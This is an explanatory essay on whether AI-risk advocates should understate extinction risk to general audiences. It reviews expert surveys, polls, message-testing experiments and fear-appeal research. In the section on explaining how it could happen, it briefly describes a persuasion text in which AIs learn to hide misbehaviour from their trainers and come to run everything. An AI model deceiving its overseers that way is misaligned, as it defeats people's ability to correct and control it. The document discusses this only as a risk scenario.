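# Whether advocates should soften stated AI risk severity for general audiences

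## What it means to soften a warning about AI

Softening a warning about artificial intelligence (AI) means describing the danger as smaller than one believes it is. Advocates, who try to persuade the public or lawmakers to reduce risks from AI, disagree about whether to do this. Many of them believe that AI could kill everyone. Some say so to any audience. Others talk about lost jobs or harm to children because they expect a general audience to disbelieve an extinction warning, feel too frightened to act, or dismiss the person who gives it.

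The stated severity of a warning about AI is how bad the speaker says the outcome would be and how likely they say it is. Speakers soften the warning when they describe the outcome as less bad or less likely than they believe it is. They can often do this by leaving something out, without saying anything false.

Suppose an advocate thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades. A stranger on a train, who is getting off in two minutes, asks what the advocate does for a living. The plain answer would be something like, "I'm trying to get governments to stop companies from building AI that's far smarter than people. I think there's a one-in-five chance it kills all of us." Few people find that easy to say to a stranger, and there are several ways to avoid saying it.

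An advocate can soften a warning by changing the subject to a milder harm, such as chatbots that hurt teenagers. Everything they say may be true, and they may care about it, but the listener won't learn what worries them most. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes an example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had urged the other guests at a dinner to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official responded with much bigger worries of their own, including superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) wiping out humanity.

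An advocate can also soften a warning by using weaker words. A stranger who hears "AI could be catastrophic" might picture a stock-market crash. But it can be hard to tell softening from accuracy, because many researchers fear a wider range of outcomes than extinction. The usual term, existential risk, covers both human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That phrase may have matched Christiano's belief exactly, but our advocate, who expects everyone to die if things go wrong, would be softening the warning by using it.

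The advocate could also mention extinction but understate the odds, saying "It's very unlikely, but the stakes are so high that somebody should work on it." Soares gives almost this sentence as an example of what not to say if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. A reader replying to the essay added that people hear appeals to tiny chances of huge disasters all the time and have learned to ignore them. Soares also considers a harder case. Some people put the overall chance of disaster fairly low only because they expect humanity to recognize the danger and change course. If they quote the low number alone, listeners will conclude that things are under control, which the speaker doesn't believe. Soares would have such people say where the present course leads.

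Advocates can also postpone the severe claim, starting with teenagers' use of chatbots and planning to bring up extinction once the listener trusts them. People dispute whether this counts as softening, and the answer seems to depend on whether the advocate ever gets to extinction. Someone teaching a series of evening classes probably will, but someone talking to a stranger on a train won't, and the stranger hears the same thing they would have heard from an advocate who had dropped the subject for good. Campaigns that run for years fall somewhere in between, because nobody knows how many of the people who join over jobs will stay long enough to hear about extinction.

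An advocate can speak gently without softening the warning. The advocate can smile, admit to being unsure, invite the stranger to disagree, and still say "one in five" and "all of us". Soares explicitly asks for courage about content rather than tone, which is compatible with telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me". Soares also grants that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause backlash, which leaves an audience more hostile than before. The campaign group ControlAI gives its supporters similar advice in *Talking to friends and the public*, which recommends that they stay calm, accept that scepticism is reasonable, and then bring the conversation back to what AI developers have themselves said about the risk.

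### What experts have said, and what they believe

The best-known extinction warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the statement was brief because people find the gravest dangers of AI hard to speak about, and a short statement might make it easier. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes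 are".

The sentence is blunt about how bad the outcome could be, but its only indication of likelihood is the word "risk". Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is 90%.

A comparable statement three years later was milder. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it down. Their statement does not use the word "extinction", but that alone doesn't make it a softening. With so many signatories, some will have feared extinction and others only a dangerous scramble, and the text is presumably one that all of them could accept. There is testimony, though, that people inside the companies tone down their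 warnings. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces.

The main evidence on how likely experts think the outcome is comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues in the field. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave three versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

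| Question: how probable is it that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The 38% comes from a fourth, more general question about the long-run effects of AI. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

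These figures are uncertain. Researchers asked about disaster from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about disaster from AI advances in general, even though the first is a subset of the second and can't be more probable. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for bias from this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule out that worried people were more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that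 newspapers reduced the results to a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That summary left out the "disempowerment" half of the question and the range of opinion among respondents.

Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander expects that both figures would be higher today.

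The results were very different when Responsible AI UK, a research programme, asked AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3% named an existential threat from out-of-control AI, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a corrective to media hype. The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

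Individuals vary even more than the surveys suggest. People in the field call a person's estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published values from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, to 20% for Bengio and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. It cautions that "doom" means extinction to some of these people and permanent disempowerment to others. Whether a statement is softened therefore depends on what the speaker believes. Yudkowsky would be softening his view if he told an audience to worry about deepfakes before extinction, whereas LeCun would be stating his. As a half-measure, an advocate at 95% might be tempted to tell a stranger that many researchers see a 10% chance. The stranger will naturally take that for the advocate's own view, so the advocate will have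 understated it without saying anything false.

### Who recommends what

MIRI advises advocates to state the risk of extinction plainly. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons: listeners notice when a speaker is being dishonest, frank talk gets a better reception, measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop superintelligence, and there may be no time to ease people into the subject over many years.

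*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages centred on existential risk have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. It was written by people at the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both work on public engagement with AI, and at the agency Blue State. The paper attributes the failure partly to psychology, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and find nothing about themselves in an extinction story. It recommends talking about harms close to people's lives, above all those affecting jobs and children, and relies partly on a ranking of which harms people say would move them to act.

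John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but wants to begin with such harms and build up to it. "We have to take side roads to get to the destination," Sherman told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of the political advocacy group Humans First also told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which McCoy regards as symptoms of the same problem the extinction camp is trying to solve.

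The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement. Leicht thinks the strongest assets of people worried about AI are their credibility as experts and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. Leicht also expects that a movement covering everyone's concerns would drop existential risk, which ought to be the central one. Leicht's argument is more about how much the general public matters than about what to tell them.

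For sceptics, a milder warning corrects an error. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", partly because AI depends on humans for its power, chips and repairs, and full automation of these would come slowly enough for people to intervene. They argue that talk of extinction could draw regulators away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They also compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any improbability. This comparison has some force against an advocate who has reduced the stated odds to "very unlikely", but much less against one who says "one in five", since the dispute is then about whether that estimate is right.

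Sherman and Soares share a fear but disagree about how to address it, while Seismic and the sceptics would tell a general audience much the same thing for quite different reasons. Much of the disagreement among advocates is about how audiences react, which can be tested.

### How survey experiments test a message

Experience has done little to settle whether softening a warning helps. Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be far more explicit about extinction. They weren't. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary industry regulation, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. Soares concedes that the episode doesn't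 show which view is right.

A survey experiment gets around this by creating the comparison. The researcher recruits, say, 2,000 people and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. One group reads an extinction warning, and the other, the control group, reads nothing or something neutral. Both then answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior fear of AI, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. If 46% of those who read the warning and 40% of the control group support a law, the estimated effect is six percentage points, with a margin of error of about four either way. The researcher can add a third group that reads about job losses to compare a blunt message with a softer one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich used an experiment to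 examine whether apocalyptic warnings draw concern away from present harms, meaning those that AI already causes or that people expect soon.

Random assignment matters because audiences otherwise select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before anyone spoke, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while AI researchers had given 16.2% in answer to a similar question. The attendees' views after the event are therefore a poor guide to what a member of the general public would think.

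Even a good survey experiment mostly measures what people say, usually within minutes of reading a text that they were paid to read and that no opponent had a chance to answer. Ticking "strongly support" takes almost no effort, and some participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Writing to a legislator, giving money or changing one's vote takes more effort and happens later, when people remember less of the text and have other things on their minds. Those actions matter most to an advocate who wants laws to change. Researchers can get closer to measuring them by offering participants a real petition to sign or by asking again after a month.

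Polls can be a poor guide to how many people will act on their opinions about AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on net, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Yet in March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, where protests are common, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One small turnout doesn't prove that people hold these opinions weakly. Most people who dislike something never protest against it, and the organisers were making a conditional demand, that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else does.

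## Whether people find an extinction warning credible

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, although advocates who soften their warnings often assume that the public wouldn't believe the real ones. Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Jacob Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the headlines just before the poll, so some of this concern may fade.

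The wording of the question also matters. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a poll of registered voters that May and June, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% thought extinction was likely. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Our advocate, who puts the chance of extinction at one in five, is asking people to take that chance seriously, not to think extinction is likely.

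Someone who hears an extinction warning from an advocate can't check it on the spot. They can judge it only by how the disaster is supposed to happen, who else expects it, how the advocate states the odds, and whether the advocate acts as if the warning is true.

### Why some people reject the warning

The most detailed evidence on disbelief dates from 2023. Days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement, Elsey and Moss polled 2,503 US adults about it for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In that poll, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Its analysis, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, groups the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and some comments fit more than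 one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 80 people, or 7% of the sample, said they disagreed because AI wouldn't cause extinction. Others expressed doubt about the danger differently, for instance by saying they trusted programmers to control AI. But the most common complaint was that the statement ranked AI risk too high, and many of the people who made it objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". A person can reject that comparison and still find AI dangerous, so an advocate can drop it without softening the stated risk. Others thought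 climate change was more urgent. Respondents younger than the median were much more likely than older ones to put other priorities first (43.3% against 27.8%).

Rethink Priorities cautions that some of these explanations may be rationalisations, since people don't always know why they hold an opinion. The sample also wasn't representative of the country. Above all, the answers are more than three years old, and some depend on what AI could do at the time. For example, one respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. In a larger follow-up, *Pulse 2024*, Elsey and Moss asked 4,890 adults how much they worried about AI and found more worry than in 2023. They measured worry rather than people's reasons for dismissing extinction, so their results don't show which of the earlier objections people still hold.

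### Explaining how it could happen

The person with the Siri problem was reasoning sensibly. People judge AI by the AI they use, and many use it for small things. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. A listener who knows only the underwhelming uses needs to hear how the same technology could become dangerous. Several of the objections from 2023 were requests for this explanation. One person asked why nobody could just shut the computer off, and another asked how an AI without a body could kill anyone.

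Noah Wilson, who now runs public workshops on AI risk, tested four short explanations on 100 Americans in a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*. Each person read one text, with 25 people per text. One listed worried experts. Another explained that AI systems pursue the goals people give them too literally and seek resources along the way. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The fourth told a story in which companies keep training visible misbehaviour out of their AIs, and the AIs learn to avoid getting caught and, over some years, end up running everything.

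Overall, 79% of readers said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), the story scored highest, at 1.88. The list of experts scored 1.52, the comparison with the child 1.36 and the explanation of goals 1.24.

These numbers are weaker than they look. Differences this large between the texts could easily have come from chance (p = 0.18), and there was no control group. Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their minds, but offered one answer for "less concerned" and three for "more". Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family. Readers also spent an average of about four minutes on the survey with the story and a minute and a half on the one with the list of experts, so the story may have done better because it held their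 attention longer. Still, the result, which cost Wilson only $125.71 to get, fits the idea that people believe a disaster more readily when they can follow the steps that lead to it.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran a more informative test in 2024, which Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. About 25 more people raised their estimate than lowered it, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

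One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that it may well be a compelling argument about music. Either way, an advocate shouldn't put much weight on people saying they found an argument compelling.

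The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human failings that powerful AI would make worse, such as people using dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AIs with bad goals came next. Only about 45 people read each argument, so a larger test could easily change the order. If the order held up, advocates who mainly fear AI acting on its own goals would be tempted to soften their message by talking about misuse instead.

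In an earlier, smaller round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments beneath each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Estimates rose on balance in the rounds without counterarguments, and Grace thinks the counterarguments explain the difference. This should worry advocates, because the public often hears counterarguments too. But the participants saw no replies to the counterarguments, whereas an advocate can reply to them in a conversation.

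Longer materials seem to change people's estimates more. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) showed 500 people a news article or video about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Georgiadis did the study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. The study had no control group, and some participants may have given a higher number the second time because they could tell that the researchers hoped for one.

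### An hour of argument at Harvard

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed an audience that heard the extinction claim unsoftened, along with objections to it. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

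People estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Answers changed most among the people who had known least about the subject.

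| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

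The audience's average confidence in its answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 73% to 85%. None of the fifteen people who knew only a little moved down, though some should have if blunt talk of extinction reliably struck newcomers as absurd.

But these people had chosen to come, and the less informed among them started out about as worried as the rest, so we can't learn much from them about how a sceptic would react. The study had no control group, so we can't know whether a milder talk, or an hour of thinking about AI in silence, would have moved them as far. They answered the same questions again right after hearing Soares speak, and may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares openly state that Soares both gave the talk and co-authored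 the study, but his dual role is still a reason for someone else to repeat it.

None of the ten people who claimed expert knowledge moved up, and two moved down. This group is too small to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the possibility that AIs trained on human writing are easier to align with human values. If so, the quality of an advocate's answers to objections will probably matter more to well-informed people than the force of the warning.

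### Quoting experts and giving odds

In Grace and Young's survey, the argument from expert opinion did worse than any other. However, Soares recommends appealing to experts in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He suggests that advocates ask a dismissive listener what the listener knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't.

A reader replying to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested a likely reason that many participants lowered their estimates of extinction risk. The argument they read gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but participants had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. Many were therefore learning that experts were less worried than they were. The reader suggested testing the views of particular people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who give higher numbers.

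Wilson's list of worried experts also mentioned a 5% chance, and 80% of its readers said it had made them more concerned. The two results may be compatible. Someone who vaguely thinks AI is 15% likely to end the world might lower that number after learning that thousands of researchers have thought about it and say 5%, yet take the danger more seriously. An advocate who wants people to care may be happy with that. But an advocate who puts the chance at 20% and quotes only the 5% could lower the estimate of the stranger on the train. The advocate can avoid this by giving their own number first and then saying how much experts disagree.

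Some advocates try to avoid arguing about numbers by saying that even a small chance of extinction matters. This is true, but it can sound like a trick, partly because the same reasoning works for any disaster with high enough stakes, so the speaker never has to show that the danger is real. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an enormous reward. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt. Most people rightly keep their wallets, because otherwise anyone could take their money by promising a large enough reward.

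The phrase "even if you think the chance is very small" is also evasive, because it attributes an estimate to the listener and leaves out the speaker's own. One reader of Soares's essay noticed that its examples of good statements mostly begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", which leaves the listener free to disagree, while the bad examples tell the listener what to conclude. Another reader had seen many comments from people who believed that AI safety advocates were relying on a tiny probability of a huge disaster, and who thought this underhanded. Those comments appeared under articles critical of effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the work on AI risk, so the commenters weren't typical of the public. Still, a listener who later learned that the advocate had believed "one in five" all along would have good reason to feel manipulated.

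Someone who believes the chance of extinction from AI is 1% can say so. That isn't a tiny risk by everyday standards. People insure their homes against fires that most of them will never have, and they don't dismiss that risk as merely theoretical.

### Deadlines and uncertainty

A respondent in the Rethink Priorities study remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Thirty-nine years later, that had not happened. In *Apocalypse now*, a review of forecasts of climate catastrophe, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out that people can only observe predictions of the end of the world failing, because nobody would be left to see one come true. A forecaster who names a year for human extinction can therefore lose credibility when the year passes but can't gain any. Rode and Fischbeck recommend that scientists make smaller predictions over shorter periods, so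 that people can judge their accuracy before having to trust the big ones.

Rode and Fischbeck reviewed forecasts and did not test how audiences react when one fails, but the lesson for AI is fairly clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, though its own forecasts are much less precise than that title. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, at one point put the 10th percentile for the arrival of superintelligence at 2027 and the 90th at 2195. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, many people will remember the title and conclude that the forecasters were wrong, even though Kokotajlo's range allowed for another 167 years.

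An advocate can follow Rode and Fischbeck's advice by making predictions that people can check, such as what AI systems will be able to do by next year, and by presenting extinction as what will happen if nobody intervenes. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" expresses complete confidence, but it states a condition instead of a deadline, so the passing of a date can't refute it. This protects the speaker from embarrassment, but it also makes the claim harder to test, and a sceptic may reasonably ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind.

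Admitting uncertainty can make a forecast more believable, depending on how the forecaster does it. Howe, MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, gave a representative sample of Americans predictions about rising sea levels. Compared with a control group, people who read a best case and a worst case along with the prediction trusted the scientists more and were more willing to accept the message. Adding only a worst case had neither effect. The benefit of giving a range disappeared when the researchers added that storm surges made the full extent of the damage impossible to predict.

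"AI could kill everyone" states only the worst case. By analogy with the sea-level study, an advocate might do better to say, "I'd put it at one in five, and I could see it being one in twenty or one in two. If we're lucky, these systems turn out to be easy to control and they cure a lot of diseases." Adding "but of course nobody can really know what a superintelligence would do" might cancel the gain in credibility. Unfortunately, that caveat is true, and the uncertainty is much greater for superintelligence than for sea level. An honest advocate may have to include it even if it makes the warning less credible.

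The analogy is loose because physics limits how fast the sea can rise, whereas the upper and lower figures for extinction are only opinions. People may also trust climate scientists for reasons that don't apply to an advocate. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely can't use the advocate's range without softening their view. They can describe a good outcome and what would have to happen first, and then say they don't expect it.

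Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. Howe and colleagues showed people a message and measured what they thought of it, so their study didn't measure reach. Outside an experiment, a forecast that mentions uncertainty may earn more trust from each reader but reach fewer readers.

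### Sounding as though one means it

The blogger Alex Wennerberg complained in November 2026 that AI researchers talk about the end of the world in the wrong tone (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written that researchers there earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. Wennerberg thought this read like a "fun little factoid". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would have left people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally, but Wennerberg felt that the many careful qualifiers in his long post obscured the threat. Wennerberg wrote of being too frightened to make charts if faced with such odds.

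Wennerberg also gives an innocent explanation. Researchers who take the danger seriously may have decided that the best response is to stay calm and study it, as a good oncologist stays calm during a consultation. But patients are used to how doctors talk and already understand what a diagnosis means. Most people have never heard someone calmly explain that everyone might die, so they can't tell whether the speaker is composed or unconvinced.

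Showing more distress has its own risks. Wennerberg says no one would doubt the sincerity of Stop AI, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and carried posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL", but also thinks they seem to have been driven a little mad. Soares wants advocates to talk about the danger as an obvious and sensible concern, arguing that listeners pick up on shame and treat an embarrassed speaker's claim as embarrassing. One reader of Soares's essay partly disagreed. If a speaker treats something as obvious when the listener has never thought about it, the listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, and won't feel free to ask questions. This reader advised stating the worry plainly and admitting that it isn't obvious.

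This evidence is all anecdotal, since none of the experiments described here varied the speaker's manner while keeping the words the same. Wennerberg may also be exaggerating the problem. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

A speaker's demands can undermine a warning as much as their tone does. Soares complained that the annual safety reports in SB 1047 looked suspiciously minor as a response to the end of the world. Wennerberg similarly finds it odd that the AI Futures Project describes most of humanity dying of biological weapons, yet treats a permanent ban on superintelligence as unrealistic and prefers building it more slowly and carefully by 2040. Hubinger's job may raise a similar doubt, because he works for a company that is trying to build very powerful AI.

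People can have good reasons for asking for less than they want. They may think that a ban would never pass, or that a careful company is better than a careless one. Listeners can't guess these reasons, though, and tend to assume that someone who asks for a small change thinks the problem is minor. Soares gives an example of how to explain such reasons without changing either the demand or the job. An AI developer could say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that ideally every AI company would be shut down, and that they are building it anyway because they think they'll do it better than the next person. Soares considers the action perhaps a bit cowardly but the statement courageous. The statement also explains to listeners why the developer is still building AI, which might otherwise make them doubt the warning.

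## What frightening messages do to attention and action

A person can believe an extinction warning and still do nothing about it. Some advocates soften their warnings because they expect frightened people to feel helpless and stop listening. Psychologists have been testing versions of this idea since the 1950s by studying fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. The messages they tested mostly urged people to look after their teeth, quit smoking or get vaccinated.

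### Judging the danger, then the remedy

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) goes through the model step by step.

Listeners first judge how bad the threatened outcome would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they get frightened and judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to avert the danger if they think they can. Otherwise, they try to get rid of their fear, and may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or feel that the speaker is manipulating them. If the speaker doesn't mention a remedy, listeners rely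 on what they already believed about their chances of averting the danger.

Suppose our advocate tells four passengers on the train, "I think there's a one-in-five chance that AI kills all of us. Governments could prevent it by agreeing to ban superintelligence, and it would help if you wrote to your senator."

| What the passenger thinks of the danger | What the passenger thinks of the remedy | What Witte's model predicts |
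|---|---|---|
| "It's only a chatbot." | "Nobody reads those letters." | Ignores the warning |
| "It's only a chatbot." | "My senator does listen." | Ignores the warning |
| "That could really happen." | "A ban would work, and letters count." | Writes the letter |
| "That could really happen." | "Some other country will build it anyway." | Avoids the subject or denies the danger |

People who see no danger ignore a warning even if the remedy is easy. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but most people assumed their homes had less radon than average, and few responded.

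Softening is supposed to help the passenger who believes the warning but thinks another country will build superintelligence anyway. If the advocate had said only that AI might cause some serious problems, this passenger would have less fear to escape from, but also less reason to write to a senator. Witte would advise describing the danger just as severely and explaining how a ban could work.

After the Chernobyl accident, European officials tried to reassure people that reactors in their own countries were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what the authorities would do to protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. Witte thinks the officials should have told people what to do instead of playing down the danger.

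The model does allow for softening in one situation. Someone who is moderately confident in the remedy becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, but only up to what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat starts to outweigh their confidence. Past that point they give up and start managing their fear. A slightly milder warning would work better on this person than the full one. People who are sure the remedy works never reach the critical point, and people who are sure nothing works reach it immediately. The case for softening therefore depends on how many listeners are in between, and researchers can look for them by comparing the effects of moderately and very frightening messages.

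### Results from hundreds of experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people saw a frightening message and others saw a milder one or none. Researchers then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the frightening messages moved people toward the messages' recommendations. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so a typical person in the frightened group ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group (no effect would be 50%).

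| Comparison | Effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening message that mentioned efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Frightening message that didn't | 0.21 | 154 |
| Frightening message that asked for a single act | 0.43 | 82 |
| Frightening message that asked for a repeated act | 0.21 | 166 |
| Most frightening message against a moderate one | −0.05 | 21 |

The last row, which bears most directly on softening, shows that the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones. If many people had been past Witte's critical point, the most frightening messages should have done worse. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.34 and 0.24. But as far as anyone can tell from these experiments, a speaker gains nothing on average by toning down a very frightening message to a moderately frightening one, or by doing the reverse.

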